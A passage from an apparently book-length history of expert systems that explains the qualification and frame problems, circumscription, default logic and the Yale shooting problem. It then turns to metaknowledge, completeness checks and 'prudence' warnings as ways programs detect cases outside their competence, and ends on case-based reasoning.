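His better-known example is the potato in the tailpipe. Ginsberg and Smith explain in *Reasoning About Action II* that turning the key starts a car only if there is petrol in the tank, the battery is connected, the wiring is intact and no potato is blocking the tailpipe. No sensible driver checks for a potato each time. Thielscher (1996) pointed out in *Causality and the Qualification Problem* that checking would not settle the matter, because someone could put a potato in while the driver walked round to the front door.

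Medical rules have the same problem. Suppose a program has the rule "if a patient's pneumonia is caused by pneumococcus, a common bacterium, give penicillin". The rule fails if the patient is allergic to penicillin, so its author adds "unless the patient is allergic". It also fails if the strain is resistant. It may need changing if the patient's kidneys are failing, since the drug will build up in the blood, or if she takes another drug that penicillin interferes with. A specialist would probably think of all these exceptions. But the rule also fails if the laboratory mixed up two samples, if the hospital's penicillin has spoiled, if the patient refuses treatment, or if she has died and nobody has updated the record. It also fails if a vet uses the program to treat guinea pigs, which penicillin often kills.

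The later exceptions have little to do with pneumonia. They come from laboratory practice, storage, law and veterinary medicine, so a specialist in infections is the wrong person to ask for them, and no one else is an obvious choice. Even with all of them added, the rule is still incomplete.

Ginsberg and Smith divided the qualification problem into three difficulties. The program's language may lack the terms to express an exception. Even if it has the terms, listing every exception may be impossible. Even with a complete list, the program might take too long to check it before every action. Ginsberg and Smith worked only on the last two difficulties.

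### Assuming that the case is normal

Exceptions are awkward to handle in ordinary logic because adding an assumption never invalidates a conclusion. McCarthy (1980) explains in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning* that each step of a proof rests on the starting assumptions or on earlier steps, so the proof still works when an assumption is added. Logicians call this property monotonicity.

Everyday reasoning is not monotonic, because a new fact can change a conclusion without contradicting the earlier facts. In his lecture on expert systems, McCarthy gave the example of someone who learns that McCarthy has a car and decides to ask him for a lift. The person drops the idea on hearing that the car is being repaired, then takes it up again on hearing that it will be ready in half an hour.

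McCarthy's remedy was to write a single condition, "unless abnormal", into a rule and to assume as little abnormality as possible. He called the method circumscription. For the pneumonia rule, the program might have these statements:

1. Ann has pneumonia caused by pneumococcus.
2. Anyone with that kind of pneumonia should have penicillin, unless she is abnormal with respect to penicillin.
3. Anyone allergic to penicillin is abnormal with respect to penicillin.
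4. Anyone infected with a resistant strain is abnormal with respect to penicillin.

Ordinary logic cannot derive a treatment from these statements, because they do not establish that Ann is normal, and she might be allergic. Circumscription uses only the minimal states of affairs that fit the statements. A state of affairs is minimal if no other fits the statements with only some of the same abnormalities. Here the statements fit a state of affairs in which nobody is abnormal, so that is the minimal one. Ann is normal in it, so the program concludes that she should have penicillin.

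Then a nurse adds a fifth statement, that Ann is allergic to penicillin. By statement 3, she is now abnormal in every state of affairs that fits the statements, so statement 2 no longer applies to her. The program no longer has a reason to recommend penicillin, although nobody edited or deleted anything. It does not conclude that penicillin would harm Ann. A doctor who later thinks of kidney failure can add another statement like statement 3 without changing the rule.

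Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist, got the same effect with default rules, which conclude C if A is believed and B is consistent with everything else believed. For Ann, A is her pneumonia, B is that she is normal with respect to penicillin, and C is that she should have the drug.

Default rules can conflict. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, used the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose that by default Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. Applying either rule to Nixon blocks the other, so there are two consistent sets of beliefs about him, which Reiter called extensions. Hanks and McDermott accepted a conclusion only if it held in every extension, which sensibly leaves open whether Nixon was a pacifist.

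The same device seemed to solve the frame problem. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy (1984) proposed treating change as abnormal. A single statement would then replace the 960 frame axioms: any fact that is true before an action is still true after it, unless that fact is abnormal with respect to the action.

### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, of Yale, complained that logicians studied the technical details of these methods while people with practical problems simply trusted them to work. They tried the methods on a short story in which a man is alive, and someone loads a gun, waits a while, and shoots him.

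Their version needs four statements:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. After loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If someone shoots him with a loaded gun, he is dead afterwards, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. Any fact persists through any action, unless it is abnormal with respect to that action.

Nothing links waiting to any change, so the gun should still be loaded when somebody fires it, and the victim should die. But two states of affairs are minimal:

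| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | The shot ends his being alive |
| Unexpected | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive | Waiting ends the gun's being loaded |

The second row comes from reasoning backwards. If the shot is normal and the victim survives it, the gun cannot have been loaded when it was fired. It was loaded after the first step, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is abnormal. This sequence is consistent with all four statements.

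Each row has exactly one abnormality, and the two abnormalities differ, so neither set contains the other and circumscription gives no reason to prefer the first row. Circumscription did not lead to the wrong answer outright. A program that accepts only what holds in both rows can conclude that the victim was alive just before the shot and either alive or dead afterwards.

Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in a third system that McDermott had developed. They also found them when they represented time another way. The conference paper won a prize, and most later work cites a revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). When McCarthy read an early draft in January 1986, he conceded that circumscription and his way of describing abnormality did not always work together as intended, and that he did not yet know which to change.

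### Repairs

Yoav Shoham's solution was to reason forwards in time. When a program has to accept an abnormality, it accepts the latest one it can. The shot comes after the wait, so the program concludes that the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that a user could specify this preference.

Hanks and McDermott argued that if the user has to work out which abnormalities to prefer and then write an axiom that produces them, the preference is the real theory of reasoning and the logic adds little. They called the axioms "hopefully harmless decorations". They also doubted that the preference is always right, since nobody would assume that the gun was still loaded after several years.

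In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg added to the many responses to the shooting problem by proposing that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about.

The repair that best answers the count of 1,000 is one that Reiter published in 1991. It has no "unless abnormal" and nothing to minimise. For each changeable fact, the author writes one statement that covers every way the fact can become true or stop being true. For the gun:

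the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it, or it was loaded already and the action was not unloading it.

Waiting neither loads nor unloads the gun, so it follows by ordinary proof that the gun stays loaded and the victim dies. With 50 changeable facts and 20 actions, this approach needs 50 such statements plus 20 that specify when each action is possible, for a total of 70 instead of up to 1,000. The statements stay short because few actions affect any given fact.

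The method depends on the words "if and only if", so the author has to know every action that can unload the gun. If a friend of the victim takes out the bullets and no statement mentions that action, the program still proves that the victim is dead. Reiter called his solution simple "(sometimes)" in the title because it did not cover actions with uncertain results or indirect effects. The statements about when an action is possible also have to leave out unlikely obstacles, such as the potato in the tailpipe.

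Thielscher showed that the potato example produces its own shooting problem. Someone tries to put a potato in a car's tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. The sensible prediction is that the potato goes in and the engine won't start. But a program that minimises the number of unexplained failures can equally well predict that the potato never goes in, perhaps because it is too heavy to lift, and that the engine starts normally, since one action fails in either case.

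Thielscher's solution takes causes into account. It treats the impossibility of an action as an ordinary fact, which is assumed false at the start unless there is evidence for it, and which other actions can change. Putting a potato in the exhaust blocks it and makes starting the car impossible, so the failure to start has an explanation, whereas a potato failing to go in for no reason does not. Shoham's preference also gives the right result here, but Thielscher objected that it cannot handle uncertain events, such as when a car is left in a neighbourhood where somebody is known to stuff potatoes into tailpipes.

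Thielscher also allowed for failures, which he called miraculous, that a program cannot explain in its vocabulary. The program assumes that no such failure happens until it observes one. If an engine then failed to start for no reason the program could express, the program would infer that its knowledge is incomplete.

Ginsberg and Smith tried to avoid writing exceptions at all. In their example, a robot moves blocks around a floor and cannot move a block to an occupied place. But if the block in the way is fastened to the one being moved, like the other end of a dumbbell, it will move out of the way unless a third block stops it. Every exception needs its own exceptions, because each has to anticipate the action's side effects. Ginsberg and Smith replaced the list of exceptions with a general constraint that two things cannot be in the same place at once. The program works out the result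 of the move and rejects the move if the result breaks the constraint. Confirming that nothing prevents an action then takes almost no extra computing.

Somebody still has to specify which constraints can block which actions. An engine can't run with a blocked exhaust, but that constraint doesn't determine whether a potato in the tailpipe stops the engine or the engine blows out the potato. Ginsberg and Smith noted that a potato in the nozzle of the space shuttle would surely not prevent a launch.

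### What "solved" covers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved", which seems fair. Logicians can now state compactly that things stay as they are unless something changes them, and can derive the expected results in stories much harder than the shooting example. Even the early methods were enough for a plain rule with exceptions, like the one about penicillin.

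None of this helps a program notice that a case is abnormal. Until the nurse enters Ann's allergy, the program makes the same recommendation MYCIN would have made. Circumscription even turns the habit that made expert systems dangerous into a principle, since it assumes that a patient with nothing unusual on record has nothing unusual about her. McCarthy was clear that its conclusions are conjectures, and that they rest on the further conjecture that the program has all the relevant facts. He suggested that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on these conclusions, but he did not specify which ones, and for the penicillin rule almost any fact could be relevant.

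A number such as MYCIN's certainty factor is another way to handle unlisted exceptions. If penicillin fails in five patients out of a hundred, a figure of 0.95 already covers failures for reasons nobody listed. McCarthy and Hayes rejected probabilities in 1969 partly because people don't ordinarily have the information to assign them. Even an accurate figure is an average, the same for Ann as for the other 99 patients.

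### Dennett's robots and Fodor's refrigerator

Philosophers took up the frame problem in a wider sense. In a story that Daniel Dennett published in 1984, a robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out. It knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers build a second robot that considers the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it is still ruling out thousands of irrelevant ones when its time runs out.

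Reiter's solution would help the second robot, which would no longer need to prove anything about the walls. Many programs avoid that work by using what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating the few facts that an action changes and ignoring the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the risk with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard and updates the cup's position but not that of a spoon inside the cup.

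The third robot's difficulty is more fundamental. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued that anything a person believes might turn out to be relevant to anything else, so no rule can mark off in advance the beliefs that an action might affect. He compared the robot to Hamlet, who did not know when to stop thinking. One reply is that a program only needs a good way to search its memory, since web search engines can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. But somebody has to think of searching for bananas and mandolins, and Fodor wanted that step explained.

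McDermott replied that people make this kind of mistake too, often failing to see a consequence of what they do even when they have all the facts they need. A program that sometimes stops reasoning too early is therefore no worse than a person. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how people choose where to stop, and that they mostly choose well enough. Fodor's point is more useful for understanding brittleness, since a physician's advantage over MYCIN was that she usually noticed the unusual fact that mattered.

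Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Turning off the refrigerator then changes every particle in the universe. Nobody would put fridgeons in a knowledge base, but the example shows that the assumption holds only if the programmer makes a sensible choice of which facts to represent.

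Hubert Dreyfus objected that rules about which facts matter in which context would not solve the problem. To apply them, a program would have to recognise the context from its relevant features, and it would need a wider context to tell which features were relevant. Defenders of classical AI expected this regress to stop somewhere. Dreyfus's side could point out that AI's successes had come in chess and other narrow settings, where the designers knew beforehand everything that could matter.

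Some philosophers have argued that neural networks, which learn from examples and do not store sentences, also face the wider problem. A network needs no frame axioms, but it still has to respond to the one unusual detail that matters in a case and disregard the many that don't. The school arithmetic problems with the small kiwis tested something close to that.

### McDermott's retreat

In 1978 Hayes called for an all-out effort to write down common sense knowledge in logic, without first building programs to use it. McDermott was among those who took up the idea, but the shooting problem, which he had helped pose, changed his mind. In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) concluded that the idea rested on the false premise that a large part of reasoning is deduction or close to it. If it is not, working out what follows logically from a set of statements is a poor way to check whether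 they are the right ones to write down.

Bobrow and Stefik (1987) replied in *Searching Beyond Reason* that McDermott had not gone far enough, and compared him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus but hopes somebody will find a flaw in the argument. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with McDermott that most reasoning is not deductive. His agreement carried some weight because he and McDermott had invented one of the three systems that failed on the shooting problem. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, said McDermott reminded him of disillusioned Communists who become fiercer than any conservative, although he thought McDermott too reasonable to fit the comparison fully. He first asked what exactly "logicism", the position under attack, was supposed to be.

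McCarthy agreed with McDermott that Hayes's programme was on the wrong track. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), he wrote that its way of describing objects in space and time got in the way of most common sense reasoning. He still kept to logic, and *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), his outline for a workshop on logical solutions, includes a reminder to answer McDermott on the frame problem.

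Later work has supported McCarthy more on the narrow question than on the broad one. The shooting problem turned out to have solutions, several of them in logic. But McDermott's doubt was about reasoning in general, and solving the shooting problem does not resolve it.

### Which failures an unstated condition explains

Several of the expert system failures described earlier look like instances of the qualification problem. The table sorts them by whether the program's vocabulary included terms for what made the case exceptional. The borrower and the Chevrolet are almost certainly imaginary, and the child with the deadly infection is hypothetical.

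| Case | Could the program express the exception? | What a rule with "unless abnormal" would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN ignored heavy drinking in a 16-year-old | Yes | The entry could have overridden the assumption that teenagers are not alcoholics |
| A lending program believed that an 18-year-old had held a job for 20 years | Yes, it had both numbers | Little by itself, but one general constraint would have caught the error |
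| MYCIN's rule withheld tetracycline from a six-year-old with a deadly infection | Only in part, because it could not compare stained teeth with death | It could have made room for the exception once somebody thought of it |
| MYCIN could not diagnose fungal meningitis in people who caught it from windblown dust | Almost certainly not | Nothing |
| MYCIN gave a cholera patient an antibiotic and no fluids | No | Nothing |
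| A skin program diagnosed measles in a car | No, every patient was a person | Nothing |

An unstated condition fully explains only the first two cases. In both, the program already contained the decisive fact, but its rules did not take that fact into account. Default reasoning is a good remedy for the drinker, and Ginsberg and Smith's constraints are a better one for the borrower, since nobody has to foresee his particular mistake. Cyc's interview rule, with its exceptions derived from general knowledge, belongs between the second and third rows.

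Adding an "unless" to MYCIN's rules would not have turned its cholera advice into advice about fluids, because the gap was in its vocabulary. The wind and car examples have the same problem. Ginsberg and Smith set this difficulty aside.

INTERNIST-1's failure on diseases missing from its list has a closer parallel in McCarthy's work. One form of circumscription assumes that the known objects are the only ones that exist. INTERNIST-1 in effect made this assumption about diseases, as the Leeds program did about its seven diagnoses. McCarthy's version is a conjecture that new facts can overturn, but the two medical programs had the assumption built into their arithmetic, and no finding a physician could enter would remove it.

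Ginsberg and Smith suggested that a program could treat a violated constraint as a sign that its description of the world is too coarse and switch to a finer one. For example, a constraint shows that one block cannot move into another's place, but not whether the first block will stop, push the second aside or break it. To predict that, the program would need a description in terms of forces. Davis's troubleshooter made a similar switch when it turned from the circuit diagram to the layout of the board. Both methods depend on a contradiction turning up, and the cholera patient's record contained none, since every entry was true and fitted MYCIN's rules.

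## Systems that try to know their own limits

To recognise a strange case without waiting for a contradiction, a program needs information about what its own knowledge covers. Researchers call this metaknowledge. In *Meta-Level Knowledge*, Davis and Buchanan (1977) defined it as knowledge about knowledge and wanted it to let a program "know what it knows". Both had worked on MYCIN, and Davis later built the circuit troubleshooter.

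Davis and Buchanan distinguished metaknowledge about the form of a program's knowledge, such as how it stores a rule, from metaknowledge about the content, such as what the rules on one topic have in common. They also distinguished metaknowledge that a person supplies from metaknowledge that the program derives from what it already contains. One kind of metaknowledge consists of rules about rules. For example, when a culture comes from a part of the body that is not normally sterile, one of these makes MYCIN skip the rules that rely on the patient's earlier organisms, because they will probably fail. Such rules help a program decide whether other rules are worth trying, not whether they are correct. Davis and Buchanan listed a rule's range of applicability among the things metaknowledge could include, but none of their examples recorded the kinds of patient for whom a medical rule holds.

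### TEIRESIAS and the missing condition

In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (1979), Davis described TEIRESIAS, a program that helped a specialist find and repair mistakes in MYCIN's rules. For each group of rules that reached conclusions about the same thing, TEIRESIAS built a "rule model", a summary of which conditions those rules usually contained and which tended to occur together. It recalculated the summaries whenever the rules changed.

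To demonstrate TEIRESIAS, Davis deleted one of MYCIN's rules and ran a case of bacteria in the blood. MYCIN wrongly listed *Pseudomonas* and left out two organisms it should have included. TEIRESIAS traced *Pseudomonas* to a rule that applies only when the organism's family is unknown. It then displayed the rules that might have established the family and prompted the specialist for any that were missing. The specialist typed a replacement: if the infection is primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood with no other known source) and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the family of gut bacteria.

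TEIRESIAS compared this rule with its model. It reported that most rules about an organism's family that mentioned the site and the infection also mentioned the portal of entry, the place where the organism got into the body. The specialist agreed to add a condition. TEIRESIAS found in the patient's record that the portal of entry was the gut and wrote that into the rule. When it ran the case again, all three errors were gone.

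The model summarised six rules, but its expectation about the portal of entry seems to have come from only two of them. The published strengths appear to be sums of certainty factors, and this pattern's strength of 1.23 matches only the sum of the rules at 0.33 and 0.90. TEIRESIAS was therefore useful for catching an oversight by a specialist who usually remembered the portal of entry. If none of MYCIN's rules had mentioned it, the model would not have included it, and the specialist's incomplete rule would have looked normal. It was also the specialist, not TEIRESIAS, who discovered that MYCIN's answer was wrong.

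A specialist could also ask TEIRESIAS which topics most needed new rules. It ranked its models of the rules on each topic by the number and strength of those rules, and started with the weakest. In Davis's example, it reported only two rules for concluding that an organism was enterococcus and offered to accept another. But TEIRESIAS needed at least two rules to build a model, so the list left out the topics where MYCIN had the fewest rules, those with one or none.

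Davis called this a first-order solution. A better one would compare how much a program contains on a subject with how much there is to know, since three rules may cover one topic completely while a hundred are too few for another. He saw no easy way to make this comparison from the stored rules alone. Even a parameter with no rules may not be a gap, because no rule could deduce a patient's name, for example.

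### "If it were true, I would know"

People often use their ignorance as evidence. Davis credited Jaime Carbonell and Allan Collins (1973) with the principle "if it were true I would know". If someone knows a subject well and has never heard that a claim about an important aspect of it is true, they have a reason to think it false. A physician asked whether penicillin commonly turns patients' hair green can answer no without ever having read a denial, because she knows the drug's common effects well and would have been told about that one. Asked the same about a drug she has never prescribed, she should say she doesn't know.

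The inference depends on her knowing how much she knows. In *Meta-Knowledge and Cognition*, Barr (1979) reviewed studies of people reasoning about their own knowledge and considered this ability a common part of human thought. A program that lacks it can still draw the conclusion, but without checking whether it knows enough to justify it. INTERNIST-1 in effect did this whenever it counted a finding against a disease because the disease's profile did not list it, whether or not the profile was thorough. Davis thought MYCIN could use the inference properly if it had a good measure of the gaps in its knowledge.

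### Filling in the table

A program can check for gaps more systematically if the possible situations are few enough to list. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes such a check for ONCOCIN, which advised Stanford physicians on treating cancer patients under experimental protocols. ONCOCIN's rules didn't use certainty factors, so each situation should lead to one definite answer.

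The checker gathered all the rules that set the same value in the same context, listed every condition they used, and made a table of all the combinations. The example below is for the dose of the drug Cytoxan in one chemotherapy regimen, in milligrams per square metre of body surface. "Low" means that the blood counts call for a reduced dose.

| Blood counts | Treatment cycle | First cycle after radiation? | Dose under the rules | Problem reported |
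|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | Yes | 250 | None |
| Low | First | Yes | 250, reduced for the counts (two rules) | Redundant rules |
| Normal | First | No | Previous dose plus 50 | None |
| Low | First | No | None | Missing rule |
| Normal | Later | Yes | 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower | None |
| Low | Later | Yes | Two rules with different doses | Conflicting rules |
| Normal | Later | No | Previous dose plus 50 | None |
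| Low | Later | No | None | Missing rule |

Both gaps concern patients with low blood counts who have not recently had radiation. The checker could print a draft of each missing rule, with the dose left blank for the specialist to fill in. Suwa and colleagues wrote that the checker found rules the cancer specialist had overlooked, but they did not say how many.

The table cannot show which of its rows make sense. A full table for a medical program would include pregnant men and alcoholic infants, so somebody who knows medicine has to cross those out. When the checker prompted the team for a rule covering one meaningless combination, they realised that several of their yes-or-no questions were really alternative answers to a single question. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes CHECK, a similar program for a Lockheed expert-system framework,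 which also looked for circular rules and rules that led to dead ends.

The number of rows doubles with each additional yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions need 1,024. More important for brittleness, the columns come from the existing rules. If a patient's kidneys are failing and none of the seven Cytoxan rules mentions kidneys, the patient still fits one of the eight rows. Once a specialist fills the two gaps, the checker will report no missing rules, and the program will have a dose for every patient, including this one.

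### Warning about values not seen before

In *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* (1996), Compton, Preston and colleagues doubted that completeness checks were much use in practice. Most of the combinations a large program could meet never occur, and experts become speculative when asked about patterns outside their experience. Compton and colleagues proposed writing no rules for such cases and having the program warn the user when one came up, which they called "prudence".

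Their example of brittleness was the pregnant man, a story they suspected was apocryphal. A program has a rule that a patient with a high level of a pregnancy hormone in a blood sample is pregnant, but nobody has entered the fact that only women become pregnant. Suppose 40 earlier patients have satisfied this rule, all of them women between 19 and 43. For each item on their records, the program has stored the values seen, or the lowest and highest if the item is a number. The next patient is a man of 35. His age is within the range, but "male" is not among the values stored for sex, so the program reports its conclusion with a warning to check it. He may have a testicular tumour that produces the hormone.

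The program needs no facts about men or pregnancy to do this, and its rules need not mention sex. TEIRESIAS could react only to conditions that appeared in rules, while Compton's program compared every item on the record except identifiers such as patient numbers, which would make every case look new.

The expert then decides whether the conclusion is right. If it is, the new value goes on the list and will not trigger a warning again. If it is wrong, the expert adds a rule, and the patient's values become the first entries on that rule's own list.

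The lists stay valid because the team added rules by a method called ripple-down rules. An expert adds a rule only after seeing a wrong conclusion, and the new rule applies only to cases that reach that conclusion by the same sequence of rules. It must include a condition that distinguishes the new case from the stored case behind the earlier rule. Old rules therefore stay in place, and the program can keep a separate list of values for each sequence. Pathologists had already used the method to build PEIRS, a large system for interpreting laboratory reports, while the system was in routine use.

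### How many errors got past the warnings

In an earlier study, an expert rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system by hand with these warnings switched on. The program warned about every error it made, but also gave needless warnings on about 40% of cases. To test the method on more data, Compton and colleagues replaced the human expert with a simulated one, a second set of rules that a learning algorithm had produced for the same task. The program began with no rules, went through the cases in random order and gained a rule when its answer was wrong.

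The main data were 21,822 thyroid test results, each with 32 items and one of 60 possible interpretations. An older expert system had supplied the interpretations, so an "error" here means a disagreement with that system, not with a physician. The other two data sets were chess endings with a rook against a pawn about to become a queen, and final positions in noughts and crosses.

| Test | Errors without a warning | Undetected errors, as a share of all cases | Needless warnings, as a share of all cases |
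|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid, every error corrected | 8% | 0.2% | – |
| Thyroid, only errors with a warning corrected | 14% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Thyroid, one list of values per conclusion | 52% | 1.4% | – |
| Chess (3,196 cases) | 19% | 0.3% | 7% |
| Noughts and crosses (958 cases) | 28% | 1.5% | 14% |

The second row comes closest to real use, since an expert who relies on the warnings won't see the errors that the program doesn't flag. The program was wrong in 2.8% of those cases. The warnings reduced the undetected errors to 0.4%, but the expert had to review 17 to 18% of the cases. The undetected share was low partly because the program was seldom wrong.

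The third row shows how much depends on what the program compares a case with. Several rules can lead to the same conclusion for different kinds of patient. If those rules share one list, the program will wrongly treat a very high reading that is normal under one rule as familiar under another, and the share of missed errors rises from 8% to 52%. Compton and colleagues concluded that their method would be hard to add to a conventional expert system, because its rules pass intermediate conclusions to one another.

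Nearly all of the 47 missed errors from the first thyroid test involved results close to normal. One slightly abnormal result does not change the conclusion that a patient is healthy, but several together may. If earlier healthy patients each had a different slightly high result, the lists would already contain all those values, and a new patient with all of them at once would trigger no warning. The problem is worse in noughts and crosses, where the significance of an X in a corner depends entirely on the other eight squares.

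A program could keep lists for pairs of items, but 32 items make 496 pairs, and more comparisons produce more needless warnings. Compton and colleagues hoped to deal with those warnings by adding a second set of rules, but had not tested the idea. The expert in the hand-built study had said he could dismiss most needless warnings on obvious grounds. For instance, a very high level of one hormone is a sign of an underactive thyroid, so the highest level yet seen is no reason to doubt that diagnosis.

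All the cases were ordinary thyroid tests, so the study did not measure warnings on patients from an entirely different field. It does bear on whether performance falls off a cliff, because the program started with no knowledge and kept meeting cases beyond what it had learned. The figures in the second row imply about 3,800 warnings, of which about 525 were for wrong answers. The program was wrong in about 14% of the cases with an unfamiliar value and about 0.5% of the rest. Errors were nearly 30 times as likely in the unfamiliar cases, but most answers were still right. That looks more like a slope than a cliff, although many of the new values probably had nothing to do with the thyroid. Counting the unfamiliar values in each case would have given a rough scale of distance from past experience, but Compton and colleagues recorded only whether there was a warning.

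### Later warnings

In 2006 Akara Prayote and Compton continued this work by replacing the simple lists with statistical tests that worked on small numbers of cases. They used the method to look for attacks in network traffic as well as for unusual patients.

Most later work concerns neural networks, which have no rule sequence to attach a list to. In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed that a network's confidence in its answer, although often too high, tends to be lower for mistakes and unfamiliar inputs than for correct answers. A program can therefore warn when the confidence falls below a chosen level. A model can also be trained to estimate how probable a whole image is, which should avoid the trouble with separate items. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that such models can fail badly. Models trained on photographs of things like frogs and lorries rated pictures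 of house numbers as more probable than the photographs.

Language models can decline to answer, but often guess. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech blamed this partly on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI published a comparison of two of its models on a set of short factual questions. One declined 1% of them, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The other declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Newer models have replaced both, but the comparison illustrates how a model can make far fewer errors by declining more often, with little loss in correct answers.

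### Why most warnings are false

When few cases lie outside a program's field, most of its warnings can be false even if it detects those cases well. Suppose a program sees 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1%) lie outside its field, and it warns on 90% of those and on 10% of the other 9,900. It gives 90 correct warnings and 990 false ones, so only about 8% of its warnings are correct.

Making the warning stricter or looser changes the balance. The first row below uses the figures just given, and the other two are invented.

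| Setting | Outside cases caught (of 100) | False warnings (of 9,900) | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on 90% of outside cases and 10% of the rest | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Stricter: 70% and 2% | 70 | 198 | 26% |
| Looser: 99% and 30% | 99 | 2,970 | 3% |

If 10% of the cases lay outside the field instead of 1%, the first setting would produce 900 correct warnings and 900 false ones. The same warning is therefore more likely to be right in a hospital that sends the program many unsuitable patients. Few designers know beforehand what share of cases will lie outside the field.

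A warning that is right 8% of the time can still be worth having. Checking the 1,080 cases that trigger it finds 90 of the 100 outside cases, and the other 10 are among the 8,920 cases that gave no warning. Finding all 100 without the warning would mean checking all 10,000 cases. If each check takes two minutes, checking the 1,080 takes 36 hours, or 24 minutes for each outside case found. That is little work to prevent a fatal dose but a lot to prevent a slightly late report, and the benefit depends on users still reading the warnings when eleven in every twelve are false. In the thyroid study, about one warning in seven was right.

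### Does a test of limits need the missing knowledge?

A sceptic could object that no program can have a complete test of whether a case belongs to its field. MYCIN would have needed knowledge of fluid loss to recognise that cholera calls for more than an antibiotic, and that knowledge would itself have filled the gap. In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues proved a similar limit for programs that learn from examples. No method can be guaranteed to learn to detect unfamiliar cases unless something restricts what those cases may look like.

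The novelty check partly answers the objection, because a program needs less knowledge to notice that something is different than to understand why it matters. If MYCIN had kept Compton's lists, and nobody had entered a cholera patient before, the organism's name would have been new and the physician would have seen a warning. MYCIN already responded to names missing from its vocabulary with "unrecognized response". The lists would extend the warning to names it accepted but had never dealt with.

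However, the check works only on what the record contains. The Chevrolet's record lists reddish-brown spots spread evenly over the body, as the record of a child with measles would, and the car's age in Lenat and Feigenbaum's version, ten, is also ordinary for a patient. The 18-year-old borrower would pass too, since other applicants have been 18 and others have held a job for 20 years, though a list of pairs would catch him. To catch the car, a designer would have to include an item that differs between cars and children, which takes at least a rough idea of what might go wrong. That idea can be much vaguer than the one needed by someone writing a rule. For example, recording each patient's sex is enough to flag the pregnant man, even if the designer has never thought about pregnancy tests.

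Rouse and Hammer (1991), in *Assessing the impact of modeling limits on intelligent systems*, proposed a way for designers, rather than the system, to find and correct the limits of a knowledge base that are likely to harm performance or safety. Designers are more likely than the system to have the missing knowledge, but this method finds only the limits that somebody thinks to look for.

Compton's method also relies on a person, since an expert reviews each warning and decides what counts as familiar. If a tired technician accepts the first report that a male patient is pregnant, the program adds "male" to that rule's list of familiar values and will report the next such case without a warning.

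## Case-based reasoning

Compton's warnings depended on whether a program had encountered a value before. A program that stores whole solved cases can also measure how closely a new case resembles each of them. The idea goes back to Roger Schank of Yale University, who argued in the early 1980s that people understand a new situation by being reminded of an old one. Janet Kolodner, a member of his group, built CYRUS, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe CYRUS as the first system that might be called a case-based reasoner. Later programs used the same kind of memory to settle labour disputes, plan meals and diagnose heart disease.

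*An Introduction to Case-Based Reasoning* (Kolodner, 1992) begins with a woman planning a dinner. She remembers a tomato tart that her vegetarian guests enjoyed, but one of the guests this time is allergic to milk. She has replaced cheese with tofu for this guest before and considers doing so again. She plans by adapting a meal that worked, without a general theory of menus.

Kolodner and others expected this approach to handle unfamiliar problems better than rules did. A MYCIN rule either matches a problem or doesn't, whereas a stored case can match in part and still provide a starting point. Kolodner argued that even a distant case can be worth adapting, particularly when the parts of a solution depend on one another. The degree of match is also a possible measure of how doubtful the program's answer is. Kolodner thought such programs would be easier to build too, because experts find it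 hard to state everything they know but easy to tell "war stories".

In 1986 Electric Boat, a shipbuilding division of General Dynamics, began developing a rule-based system for choosing and fitting valves in ships' pipelines. The first tests went well, but the system soon proved brittle and hard to maintain, so the company replaced it with a case-based one. The new system went into service in 1990 and handled 20,000 non-standard problems in about ten months. Aamodt and Plaza report an estimated saving of $240,000, about 10% of the cost of the earlier manual procedures. Because the comparison is with manual work, it does not show that the case-based system was less brittle than the rule-based one.

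### From the nearest case to an answer

Aamodt and Plaza divide case-based reasoning into four steps. The program retrieves the most similar case, reuses its solution, revises that solution if it turns out to be wrong, and retains the result for future use.

Retrieval needs a measure of similarity. A common one compares the new case with a stored case feature by feature and takes a weighted average:

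similarity = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Each s is the similarity on one feature, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (the same), and each w is the weight of that feature.

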